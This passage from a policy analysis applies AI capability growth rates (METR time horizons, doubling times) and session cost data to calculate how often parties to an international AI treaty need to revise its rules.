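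Near the top of the test's range, the estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR examined this in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. An analyst changed the model's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks.

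The choice of tasks mattered even more. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did so well on five public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Leaving out the public tasks changes the growth rate a lot if the calculation uses few models. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Comparing these two models gives a doubling time of 2 months with all the tasks and nearly 5 months with only the private ones, if the older model's score stays the same without the public tasks.

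Noise in the task-length estimates adds a further bias. The tasks that METR lists as longest probably include many whose length it has overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. One correction that METR tried would lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. This error affects the newest models most, so it makes growth look faster than it is.

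Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but people take a long time to do them. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a horizon of one working week would reach about 600 hours in 14 months. An expert working full time needs 3.6 months to complete a 600-hour task, so from then on, timing one person on one task at the frontier would take longer than the horizon takes to double. The treaty body would have to prepare tasks well before they were needed to test any model, or rely on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

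### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizon

Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

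An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line without changing its slope. If D is 3.6 months, a 10% error in either direction gives a range of about 3.2 to 4.0 months.

A rule tied to an absolute level would be far more sensitive to measurement error. If the parties agreed to meet when systems reached 100-hour tasks, the same factor of 2.3 could move the meeting more than four months earlier or later. They can still state their tolerance as a level if they measure the present frontier and the limit with the same tasks and timings, because most of the error then cancels.

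ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could change the slope, and has asked METR for the data to test it. Stronger experts may have done the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short ones. Suppose models go from 1-hour tasks to tasks recorded as 16 hours in 16 months. That is four doublings, so the doubling time D is 4 months. If an ordinary expert would need 32 hours for the longer tasks, the models have doubled five times, and D is 3.2 months.

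### Late results and hidden models

Even a perfect test would give its results late. METR makes about a thousand runs per model, which could in theory be finished in a day. In practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because runs are interrupted, tasks need repair and there are manual checks to do. Publication can take longer still. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results 15 days after the model's release, but took 77 days to add Gemini 3 Pro. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier horizon grows by more than 60% in 77 days. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had no published horizon.

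Developers have models working before they release them, and outsiders cannot see how long the delay is. A constant four-month delay would make public data four months late without changing the measured growth rate, but a changing delay distorts that rate. If the delay lengthens from two months to five over a year, the models released that year show only nine months of internal progress. A true doubling time of three months would then appear as four months in public data.

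Something like this may have happened in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

### The case for acceleration

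Those internal data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its records and staff. According to Mowshowitz, METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The measure was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. If each index point corresponds to a fixed number of doublings in task length, a doubling time of 4.3 months in the earlier period would have fallen to about 2.2 months, with a range of 1.4 to 3.3.

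METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. The public has to take this attribution on trust much more than the pace itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. The cause matters more to a treaty than the size of the speed-up, because a speed-up from a single increase in spending would level off when the spending did, whereas if AI is the cause, better models could produce still better models sooner.

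Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much research help a doubled pace implies. Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster who works at METR but took no part in the study. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows as before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.
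2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute), so with compute fixed, a rate two to three times as high needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the labour needed to keep up the pace. Cotra's very uncertain total is about ten times.

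Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times. This is strikingly close to the model's estimate, though people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model's assumptions are rough. If such gains kept compounding, Cotra's view that the simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year would be fair.

Her third step also gives a reason to expect slowing. If the gain stayed at ten times, progress would gradually slow, because each new improvement would take more labour than the last. The doubled pace lasts only if AI's contribution keeps rising. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

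### The case for slowing

The most specific prediction of a slowdown comes from *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which argues that the pace will probably drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that spending fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double before it takes up the whole budget, and after that the spending can grow only as fast as the budget does. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so METR's trend does not yet show the drop. However, the predicted period has another year left, and the slower growth in new computing capacity also suggests a slowdown.

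Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on choosing good directions, and models improve slowly at that, their effect on research could stop growing while their coding horizon kept doubling.

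Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and disputes that the measured trend describes real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. For the frontier on September 1, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google. When he compares the same models, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

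Even a gap in level this large does not change the review interval, for the same reason that the factor of 2.3 did not. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that slower growth continued, the interval should be longer, and a treaty body that relied on METR's tasks would schedule its sessions much too close together for systems in real use.

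This evidence calls for caution because four months is a very short window and employees tend to give harder work to better models, which holds down the measured success rate even as the models improve. The same OpenAI report's results are quite different at lower success rates. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided about 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, so the odds of success rose to 2.9 times their earlier level in seven months. On METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where halving the task length doubles the odds, this equals a doubling time of about 4.6 months. Naam's 12-minute figure suggests a flatter curve for OpenAI's tasks, which would make the doubling time even shorter. His evidence is therefore strong against reading a METR horizon as the length of job one can safely delegate, but weak against the growth rate.

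Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports Naam on the level of capability. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. A single round of testing cannot show how quickly that shortfall is closing.

### How forecasts have fared

Cotra made a forecast on January 14, 2026 that tests the method. The longest measured horizon was then about 5 hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

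Weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra conceded that her forecast had been too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Steady growth from 5 hours in November 2025 to her median would have reached 12 hours in July, five months after the model arrived in early February. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would mean almost no progress since November. The later report of a working week is firmer evidence. If that means 40 hours, the frontier had reached her 80th percentile before the end of the year, although on a different set of tasks.

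She knew about the faster recent trend but moved her forecast only part of the way towards it. METR's staff made a similar mistake about the pace of research. Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

People have also overestimated the growth rate. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. A treaty body that had based its review interval on those arguments would have met too often.

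The largest revision came in November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every contributor judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the contributor with the shortest timeline had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. This forecast is less independent than it looks, because the group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If the redacted parts of METR's study supported a smaller effect, both forecasts would weaken. The group also assumes no large deliberate slowdown in AI, but some of the proposed treaties would impose one.

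### How far ahead a trend can carry

It is still unclear which curve the data follow. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the enlarged task set and finds that they match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

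A small calculation shows how late such a disagreement appears. Start with a doubling time of four months and let each doubling take the same time as the last, 10% longer, or 10% less:

| Each new doubling takes | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 6.7 times | 106 times |
| The same time | 8 times | 512 times |
| 10% less time than the last | 10 times | 3.8 million times |

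The three cases lie within the error of METR's test after one year but are very far apart after three. By then the last number has little meaning, except that the trend must have broken down at some point before. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 rested on 32 months of releases, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so a three-year interval would project the trend further forward than the data go back.

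For a first treaty calendar, 3.6 months is a reasonable central value for the doubling time of task length, with 2 months as the fast case and 7 months as the slow case. The fast case applies the doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic to the 4.3-month trend, and the slow case is METR's original long-run estimate. The central value has the most support, because several measurements from 2026 are close to it. The fast case depends on one company's partly redacted data, and frontier models have improved faster than the slow case since about 2024.

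## Calculating the longest acceptable interval

Suppose the parties' experts finish collecting data on 1 January, the parties meet on 1 April, and the new rules take effect on 1 July. The lag L is six months, so the rules are based on six-month-old data when they take effect. If the next round runs a year later, these rules stay in force until the following 1 July, when the data behind them are 18 months old. In general, the data are T + L old when the parties replace the rules based on them.

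Over that time the measured quantity grows by a factor of 2^((T + L)/D), which must not exceed the tolerance factor F:

2^((T + L)/D) ≤ F

Taking logarithms to base 2 and moving the lag to the other side gives the longest acceptable interval:

T = D × log₂(F) − L

The term log₂(F) is the number of doublings the parties can tolerate. It is 2 when F is 4, about 3.3 when F is 10 and about 6.6 when F is 100.

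Engineers who design communication networks use the same sum. Operators who receive reports from a distant sensor know only what the last report contained, and that information ages until the next report arrives. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) defines the "peak age" as the age of the information just before an update arrives. This age equals the delay of the previous report plus the time between the two arrivals.

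Planning on the average age, L + T/2, instead of the maximum would make the interval too long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of six months and a tolerance of 10, it would allow an interval of about 12 months instead of 6. By the time new rules took effect, the quantity would have grown about 32-fold. *Optimizing Age-of-Information in a Multi-class Queueing System* (2015) makes a similar argument in engineering, that in many systems the longest delay, not the average, determines how much performance suffers.

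### What the formula gives

The table shows the longest acceptable interval, in months, assuming a six-month lag. The first three doubling times are the fast, central and slow cases for task length from the previous section. The last is Epoch AI's figure for newly added computing capacity.

| Doubling time | F = 4 | F = 10 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −2 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 6.0 | 17.9 |
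| 7 months | 8.0 | 17.3 | 40.5 |
| 9 months | 12.0 | 23.9 | 53.8 |

A tolerance of 10 means something different for each kind of measurement. Ten times as much new computing capacity may require only more inspectors, while tasks ten times as long may require new safeguards.

The formula also works backwards, which is useful for questioning a proposed interval. A conference every three years, with a six-month lag, lets data become 42 months old. That implies a tolerance of about 25 at a doubling time of 9 months, and about 3,250 at 3.6 months. Negotiators could perhaps defend a tolerance of 25 for a rule on data-centre inspections, but it is hard to imagine a safeguard for autonomous systems that would still fit after about 3,250-fold growth.

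Halving the doubling time cuts the interval by more than half, because the lag does not shrink when AI progress speeds up. With a tolerance of 10 and a lag of six months, reducing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8 cuts the interval from six months to zero.

### When the answer is close to zero or below it

A result of 1.2 months is already impractical. The parties would meet every five weeks, but each set of rules would take six months to get from data to legal force. About five rounds would therefore be under way at once, and negotiators would be revising rules that had not yet taken effect.

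A negative result means no schedule of sessions can meet the tolerance. At a doubling time of 2 months, the quantity grows eightfold during the six-month lag alone. Even if parties with a tolerance of 4 met continuously, every new rule would arrive too late. The smallest tolerance that any schedule can satisfy is 2^(L/D), which is 8 at a doubling time of 2 months, 3.2 at 3.6 months and 1.6 at 9 months.

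A shorter lag can help here, but more meetings cannot. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a tolerance of 4, cutting the lag from six months to two lengthens the interval from 1.2 months to 5.2. A wider tolerance also helps, provided the parties write rules with more margin, such as a lower cap. Raising F without changing the rules only changes the review schedule, not how much growth the rules can withstand.

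The parties can also delegate updates to a smaller body that acts between sessions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an extreme version, in which AI chips are fitted with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. Major states would sign each update, which would expire after a set time, such as three months. A chip without a current update would lock down. Aarne and Petrie would start with shorter lifetimes, perhaps a month, lengthen them as the software settled, and shorten them again if AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

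This reverses the usual default, under which old rules continue if the parties fail to agree. With expiry, however, one state could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If the lag were one month and the doubling time 3.6 months, growth would reach a factor of about 2.2 before a three-month rule was replaced, and one three-month extension would raise that to about 3.8. They also warn that if an extension needed only a few signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

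### How long the lag really is

Six months is achievable in theory. METR took 77 days to publish one of its slower results. Two weeks to prepare the session and the specimen treaty's 90 days for silent acceptance of an amendment bring the total to about six months, as long as nobody objects.

Real agreements have taken longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear arms reduction treaty START I in 1991, and Scher and colleagues note that it entered into force only in 1994. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties for the most capable general-purpose models began 20 months later, in August 2025 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Both were new instruments, so they are only a rough guide to how long an amendment would take. But if a revision took 20 months from agreement to application, and the data were three months old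 at the session, the lag would be 23 months. With a tolerance of 10 and a doubling time of 9 months, the parties could then wait about seven months between sessions. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, they would need a tolerance of at least 84 for any schedule to work.

The first part of the lag is easy to underestimate because a new publication can contain old data. Kumar and Manning published their forecast of the number of large AI models in April 2025 but fitted it to models from 2017 to 2023. Their database lagged new releases by a few months, so the entries for 2024 were probably incomplete. The newest data in the fit were therefore nearly 16 months old at publication. A treaty with inspectors should provide more recent data. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires parties to update their registers of AI chip clusters at least every 90 days.

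The same draft gives parties 120 days after entry into force to find their chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. A revised rule of that kind would need a similar period before it changed anything in practice. The lag should include those four months, which would raise it from six months to ten. At a doubling time of 3.6 months and a tolerance of 10, the interval would fall from six months to two.

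If the lag varies from round to round, the lag of the next revision determines how old the data behind the current rules will be when they lapse. Suppose this year's revision takes four months from data to legal force and the next one takes ten, because a party delays its consent. This year's data will then be T + 10 months old when the rules based on it lapse. The parties should therefore assume a slow round when they set the interval.

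A treaty body could at least keep its data current by updating the figures in its session papers until the day the meeting opens. Costa and colleagues analyse a similar policy, which discards a report waiting in a queue as soon as a newer one arrives.

### Choosing the tolerance factor

Since the parties must choose F themselves, the natural starting point is the distance to a capability that they have named as dangerous.

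METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the capability thresholds that AI companies have set in their policies, and one of Meta's can be turned into a rough tolerance. It concerns AI that finds and exploits software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. One person works about 170 hours in a month. If the frontier's time horizon is a 40-hour working week, the threshold is about 4 times as long, and the interval at the central doubling time is 1.2 months. A team of four would work 680 hours, which makes the threshold 17 times as long as the time horizon and the interval nearly nine months.

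The same sentence in a company policy therefore supports a session every five weeks or every nine months, depending on how one counts the team. Completing half of METR's tasks at a given length also differs from breaking into well-defended software. If a model can already do what the threshold describes, F is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives minus six months, which means the parties should have begun work on the new rule half a year ago.

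Distance is easier to work with when measured in training compute. A safety framework on METR's website, written for developers still below the frontier, commits the developer to forecasting how much compute its models would need to cross a set of hazard thresholds. Dividing that forecast by the compute of the largest current run gives the tolerance, F, directly. If the largest run used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the forecast for crossing the threshold were 2 × 10²⁶, F would be 10. The forecast may be wrong, but the parties can check it against each new model.

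Some rules include a margin from the start. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests that regulators could set a compute threshold about an order of magnitude lower than they otherwise would, to allow for later improvements to models that developers have already trained. Any part of the margin used up by those improvements can't also cover more efficient training, so the tolerance used to calculate the interval may be less than 10. Suppose a cap on training compute becomes less effective as efficiency triples each year, a doubling time of 7.6 months. The full tenfold margin would allow an interval of 19 months. But if better prompting, tools and fine-tuning used up a factor of 3, only a factor of 3.3 would remain for more efficient training, and the interval would be seven months.

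The acceptable interval also depends on how much harm an outdated rule could do before it is replaced, and whether anyone could undo that harm. If a reporting duty falls behind, officials lose some information but can ask for it later. If a rule on releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) falls behind, a model released a month before the rule changes stays released. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, which is why their draft restricts only further training of them. Parties might accept a tolerance of 100 for the reporting duty but want 4 or less for the release rule, and the review interval would be calculated from the stricter number.

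Enforcement puts a ceiling on F, regardless of what the parties would tolerate. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small an illegal computing facility can get before inspectors can no longer find it, a limit they call the "enforcement breaking point". Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 chips of the H100 class, but may miss smaller ones. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 such chips today. Once efficiency has improved tenfold, a facility at the edge of detection will be enough. If efficiency triples every year, this takes about 25 months, and with a six-month lag the parties must meet within 19. If they meet later, a stricter cap would not restore the old level of safety, because they could not enforce it by satellite. They would need informants, sales records or other sources, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect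 to become scarcer too as facilities shrink.

Company policies offer a few precedents for setting the tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its full set of safety tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. This is a tolerance of 4 with a time limit as a backstop. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, it would quadruple in 6.7 months, so the two triggers would fall close together. A later version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports.

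These numbers suit a company that can test a model within weeks. If a treaty used the fourfold figure with a six-month lag, its review interval would be less than one month.

Google DeepMind's policy says it may test more often if the rate of progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, but it doesn't state its tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policy 10% on evaluation frequency and criticizes it for not describing the buffer or what determines how often the tests run. A treaty that promised sessions "as progress requires" would deserve the same score because it would also leave its tolerance unstated.

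The voting rule will also affect F. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every major state must approve a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant one effectively sets the risk tolerance of the whole system. A cautious state that wants a tolerance of 4 can insist on an early meeting, but it cannot get stricter rules there if a partner accepts 100. States will therefore find it easiest to settle F, like the review date, when they sign the treaty.

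### Planning on an uncertain rate

With a tolerance of 10 and a lag of six months, the central doubling time of 3.6 months gives an interval of six months. The slow case of 7 months gives an interval of 17 months, and the fast case of 2 months gives about 19 days. The parties have to pick one interval without knowing which rate will hold.

The consequences of a wrong choice follow from the formula. If they plan on one doubling time and another turns out to be true, the quantity grows by

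F^(planned doubling time ÷ true doubling time)

before the new rules take effect. The lag drops out, because the planned interval already allows for it. For a tolerance of 10:

| Parties plan on | Interval | Growth if the truth is 2 months | If 3.6 months | If 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6 months | 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.6 months | 6.0 months | 63 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
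| 7 months | 17.3 months | 3,200 times | 88 times | 10 times |

The two possible errors are not equally serious. If the parties plan on 3.6 months and the true figure is 7, they hold almost three times as many sessions as they needed, which takes money and attention (the next section quantifies this). If they plan on 7 and the true figure is 3.6, rules that can handle only tenfold growth will face 88-fold growth.

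Forecasters normally blend rival estimates. Kumar and Manning had two figures for the yearly growth of computing power used for AI, 3.4 times and 6.3 times. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily as the higher one, called the weighting subjective, and arrived at 4.1 times. That is reasonable for predicting how many models will exist in 2028, where errors in either direction are equally bad, but it is too lenient as the basis for a limit. With a tolerance of 10 and a six-month lag, the blended rate allows an interval of 13.6 months. If the faster estimate were right, growth would reach 20 times, twice the tolerance. More generally, parties who plan on the median estimate should expect to exceed their tolerance about half the time.

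Planning on the fast end would avoid this, but nobody will convene a diplomatic conference every 19 days. The solution is to shorten the lag for decisions that can be made quickly. If a technical body could go from new test results to a new threshold in one month, it could plan on a doubling time of 2 months and still meet only every 5.6 months. One month is optimistic but not absurd, given METR's fastest result (15 days) and the specimen's emergency procedure. The full conference could then plan on the central estimate and meet every six months, while the technical body covered the fast case for anything that can be expressed as a number. Changes to the articles themselves could still come too late if the fast case came true.

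### Letting thresholds move between sessions

Every calculation so far assumes that a threshold stays fixed until the parties change it. *Indexing* instead adjusts the threshold automatically to follow a forecast. Heim and Koessler describe this option for compute thresholds and add that regulators should still be able to revise an indexed threshold.

Under indexing, expected growth no longer uses up the tolerance. Only the error in the forecast does. Call the forecast doubling time D′. After a time t, the quantity has grown by 2^(t/D) and the threshold has moved by 2^(t/D′), so the two have drifted apart by a factor of 2^(t × |1/D − 1/D′|). Keeping this drift within F until the new rules take effect gives

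T = log₂(F) ÷ |1/D − 1/D′| − L

Suppose the parties forecast a doubling time of 3.6 months and have a tolerance of 4. The table shows how old the data can get (T + L) before a fixed threshold and an indexed one are each wrong by a factor of 4.

| True doubling time | Fixed threshold | Threshold indexed at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | No limit |
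| 4 months | 8 months | 72 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 14.8 months |

An accurate forecast allows a much longer interval between reviews. If the true doubling time is 4 months, about 10% off the forecast, the error takes six years to reach a factor of 4. A six-year interval would still be too long because the trend itself could change long before then, but forecast error of this size would no longer be the limiting factor.

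In the bottom row, where the true doubling time is 7 months, indexing gains the parties less than a month because the indexed threshold overshoots almost as fast as a fixed one falls behind. If the forecast growth rate is more than double the true one, indexing is worse than keeping the threshold fixed.

The main advantage of indexing the threshold is that the parties can guarantee the same limit on error over a much longer interval. They don't know the true doubling time, only that it probably lies between 2 and 7 months. If they index at 3.1 months, the midpoint of that range in terms of growth rate, the error stays within a factor of 10 for 18.6 months wherever in the range the true value lies. With a six-month lag, this allows an interval of 12.6 months, compared with 19 days for a fixed threshold with the same guarantee.

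The guarantee treats errors in either direction as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose a cap on training compute starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and halves every 3.6 months to account for more efficient training, while the compute needed for a given result halves only every 7 months. After 14.8 months the cap is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, although a cap of 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP would have been as strict as the original. The lower cap blocks some harmless projects but doesn't allow any dangerous ones.

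The second case is a duty to test every model that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The parties again assume a doubling every 3.6 months and raise the threshold at that rate, but the compute used by the largest runs doubles only every 7 months. After 14.8 months the threshold has risen from 10% to 40% of the largest run, and after about two years it exceeds the largest run, so the duty applies to nobody. The same forecast error is harmless to safety in the first case but ruinous in this one. An index that lowers a cap should therefore assume fast growth, and one that raises a threshold should assume slow growth.

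Caution has drawbacks even for the falling cap. If the parties indexed it at 2 months and the true figure were 7, the cap would be ten times too strict within about nine months. It would also reach the point where enforcement breaks down sooner, and give developers a good reason to lobby their governments to leave the treaty.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall is disputed. Kumar and Manning show why regulators might want it to rise. They estimate that about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 and that 103 to 306 will have by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would instead catch a median of 14 to 16 models each year, which would keep inspectors' workload steady. Aarne and Petrie also think that governing the moving frontier will probably be enough, because the developers with the most compute will continue to have the most capable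 systems and can use them to defend against weaker ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the opposite worry, that dangerous capabilities will need less and less compute and so become available to more actors. If a given capability stays dangerous however far the frontier advances, a rising threshold will exempt models that are still dangerous. Heim and Koessler take a position between these two. They treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because society may also get better at coping with a given capability. In that case, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise.

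How a threshold should change over time probably depends on the danger. Frontier AI can help defenders patch software before weaker models are used to attack it, so a threshold for cyber risks might safely rise. It is much less clear that frontier AI could protect people from a new pathogen in time. Until the parties have evidence of a working defence, the cautious choice is to index a cap downwards and relax it only when a review session decides to, not automatically by formula.

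## Weighing the cost of frequent sessions

The tolerance formula gives the longest the parties may wait between sessions, but it does not include the cost of holding one. It would set the same date whether a session cost nothing or a billion dollars. To choose well, the parties have to compare the cost of sessions with the harm that outdated rules do between sessions.

### What sessions cost

The direct costs are small by government standards. The United Nations' *Estimated cost of the 2010 Review Conference of the Parties* (2008) puts a whole five-year NPT cycle, with three preparatory sessions and the conference itself, at $8.7 million to $13.4 million, including $4.0 million to $7.6 million for the conference. Documents account for nearly all of the difference between the low and high estimates. The secretariat prepared the higher one in case delegations kept submitting as many documents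 as they had at the first preparatory session. In that estimate, documents make up two thirds of the cost before overheads and meeting services a tenth, so limiting pages would probably save more than shortening a meeting.

Smaller regimes pay less. For the Biological Weapons Convention, the United Nations' *Estimated costs of the Preparatory Committee and Seventh Review Conference* (2010) put a 14-day conference at $1.1 million and the conference services for a three-day preparatory meeting at $218,200. Expert talks on autonomous weapons cost even less. The United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025) put them at $325,400 for ten days and $560,000 for twenty, or about $23,500 for each extra day. Much of the cost is fixed, so a few long sessions cost less than many short ones. Under the convention that covers these talks, the United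 Nations expects to spend $88,400 on a one-day conference and only a little more, $99,400, on a three-day preparatory meeting.

The UN climate talks show roughly what a permanent process costs. Nearly 200 countries agreed on a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, 10% more than for the previous two years (Abnett, *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*). The draft decision, *Administrative, financial and institutional matters* (UNFCCC, 2025), funds 201 secretariat posts from this budget. It also estimates €16.2 million for a fund that supports participation, more than the €11.7 million it reserves for interpretation, translation and other conference services in case the UN's regular budget does not cover them.

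None of these budgets include what governments spend on their own delegations. Diplomats from 130 states attended the 2026 NPT conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). If each state sent five people for four weeks and spent $400 a day on each of them, the total would be $7.3 million, excluding flights and salaries. That is close to the UN's higher estimate for running a whole conference.

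For small states, the scarce resource is people. Belize, Nauru and Sierra Leone each owed only $14 for the summer 2024 NPT preparatory session, according to the list of unpaid bills in the United Nations' *Financial report* (2024), but a state still has to send someone. In 2026, a diplomat who covered both nuclear and biological weapons faced about 38 days of formal meetings, roughly 20 for the NPT and 18 for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks on autonomous weapons would add at least ten more. A handful of governments and the EU sponsored 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session of the biological weapons working group, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). An AI treaty with a two-week session every six months, and a two-week preparatory meeting before each, would take another 40 days a year. A state with one expert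 for the whole field would miss some of these meetings and have to accept rules that others wrote.

Late payment is a separate problem. The UN starts work on an NPT session only after the parties have paid for it, and in 2007 and 2008 its staff spent much time chasing overdue payments. Three days before the 2024 session opened, states owed $610,781, about half of it for that session. The nuclear-weapon states pay 55% of the total, and the United States wants a new formula for dividing that share, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Parties that meet twice a year would need a standing budget, because a separate bill for each session would let any large payer delay the session.

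The largest costs of a session may not appear in its budget. For example, a session could weaken the rules, and the parties can put a rough price on that risk. If the chance is 2% and the damage would equal 100 session budgets, the risk adds two budgets to the expected cost of each session, bringing the total to three times the budget.

### The square-root rule

Call the full cost of a session C. Suppose that outdated rules do no harm on the day they take effect, harm worth k a month after one month, 2k a month after two months, and so on. Over an interval T the harm averages kT/2 a month, so the total cost per month is

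C/T + kT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/k)

If a session costs $18 million (C) and the monthly harm from outdated rules grows by $1 million every month between sessions (k), the best interval is √36, or six months. The parties then spend $3 million a month on sessions and lose an average of $3 million a month to outdated rules. Meeting every three months or every twelve would raise the total from $6 million a month to $7.5 million. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two therefore costs only 25% more, which matters because nobody will know C or k precisely.

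Halving the doubling time D roughly doubles k, which shortens the best interval by a factor of √2, or about 30%. In this example, it falls from 6 months to 4.2. Under the tolerance formula, the same change cuts the interval by more than half. The reduction is smaller here because the parties respond to faster growth partly by meeting more often and partly by accepting rules that are more out of date.

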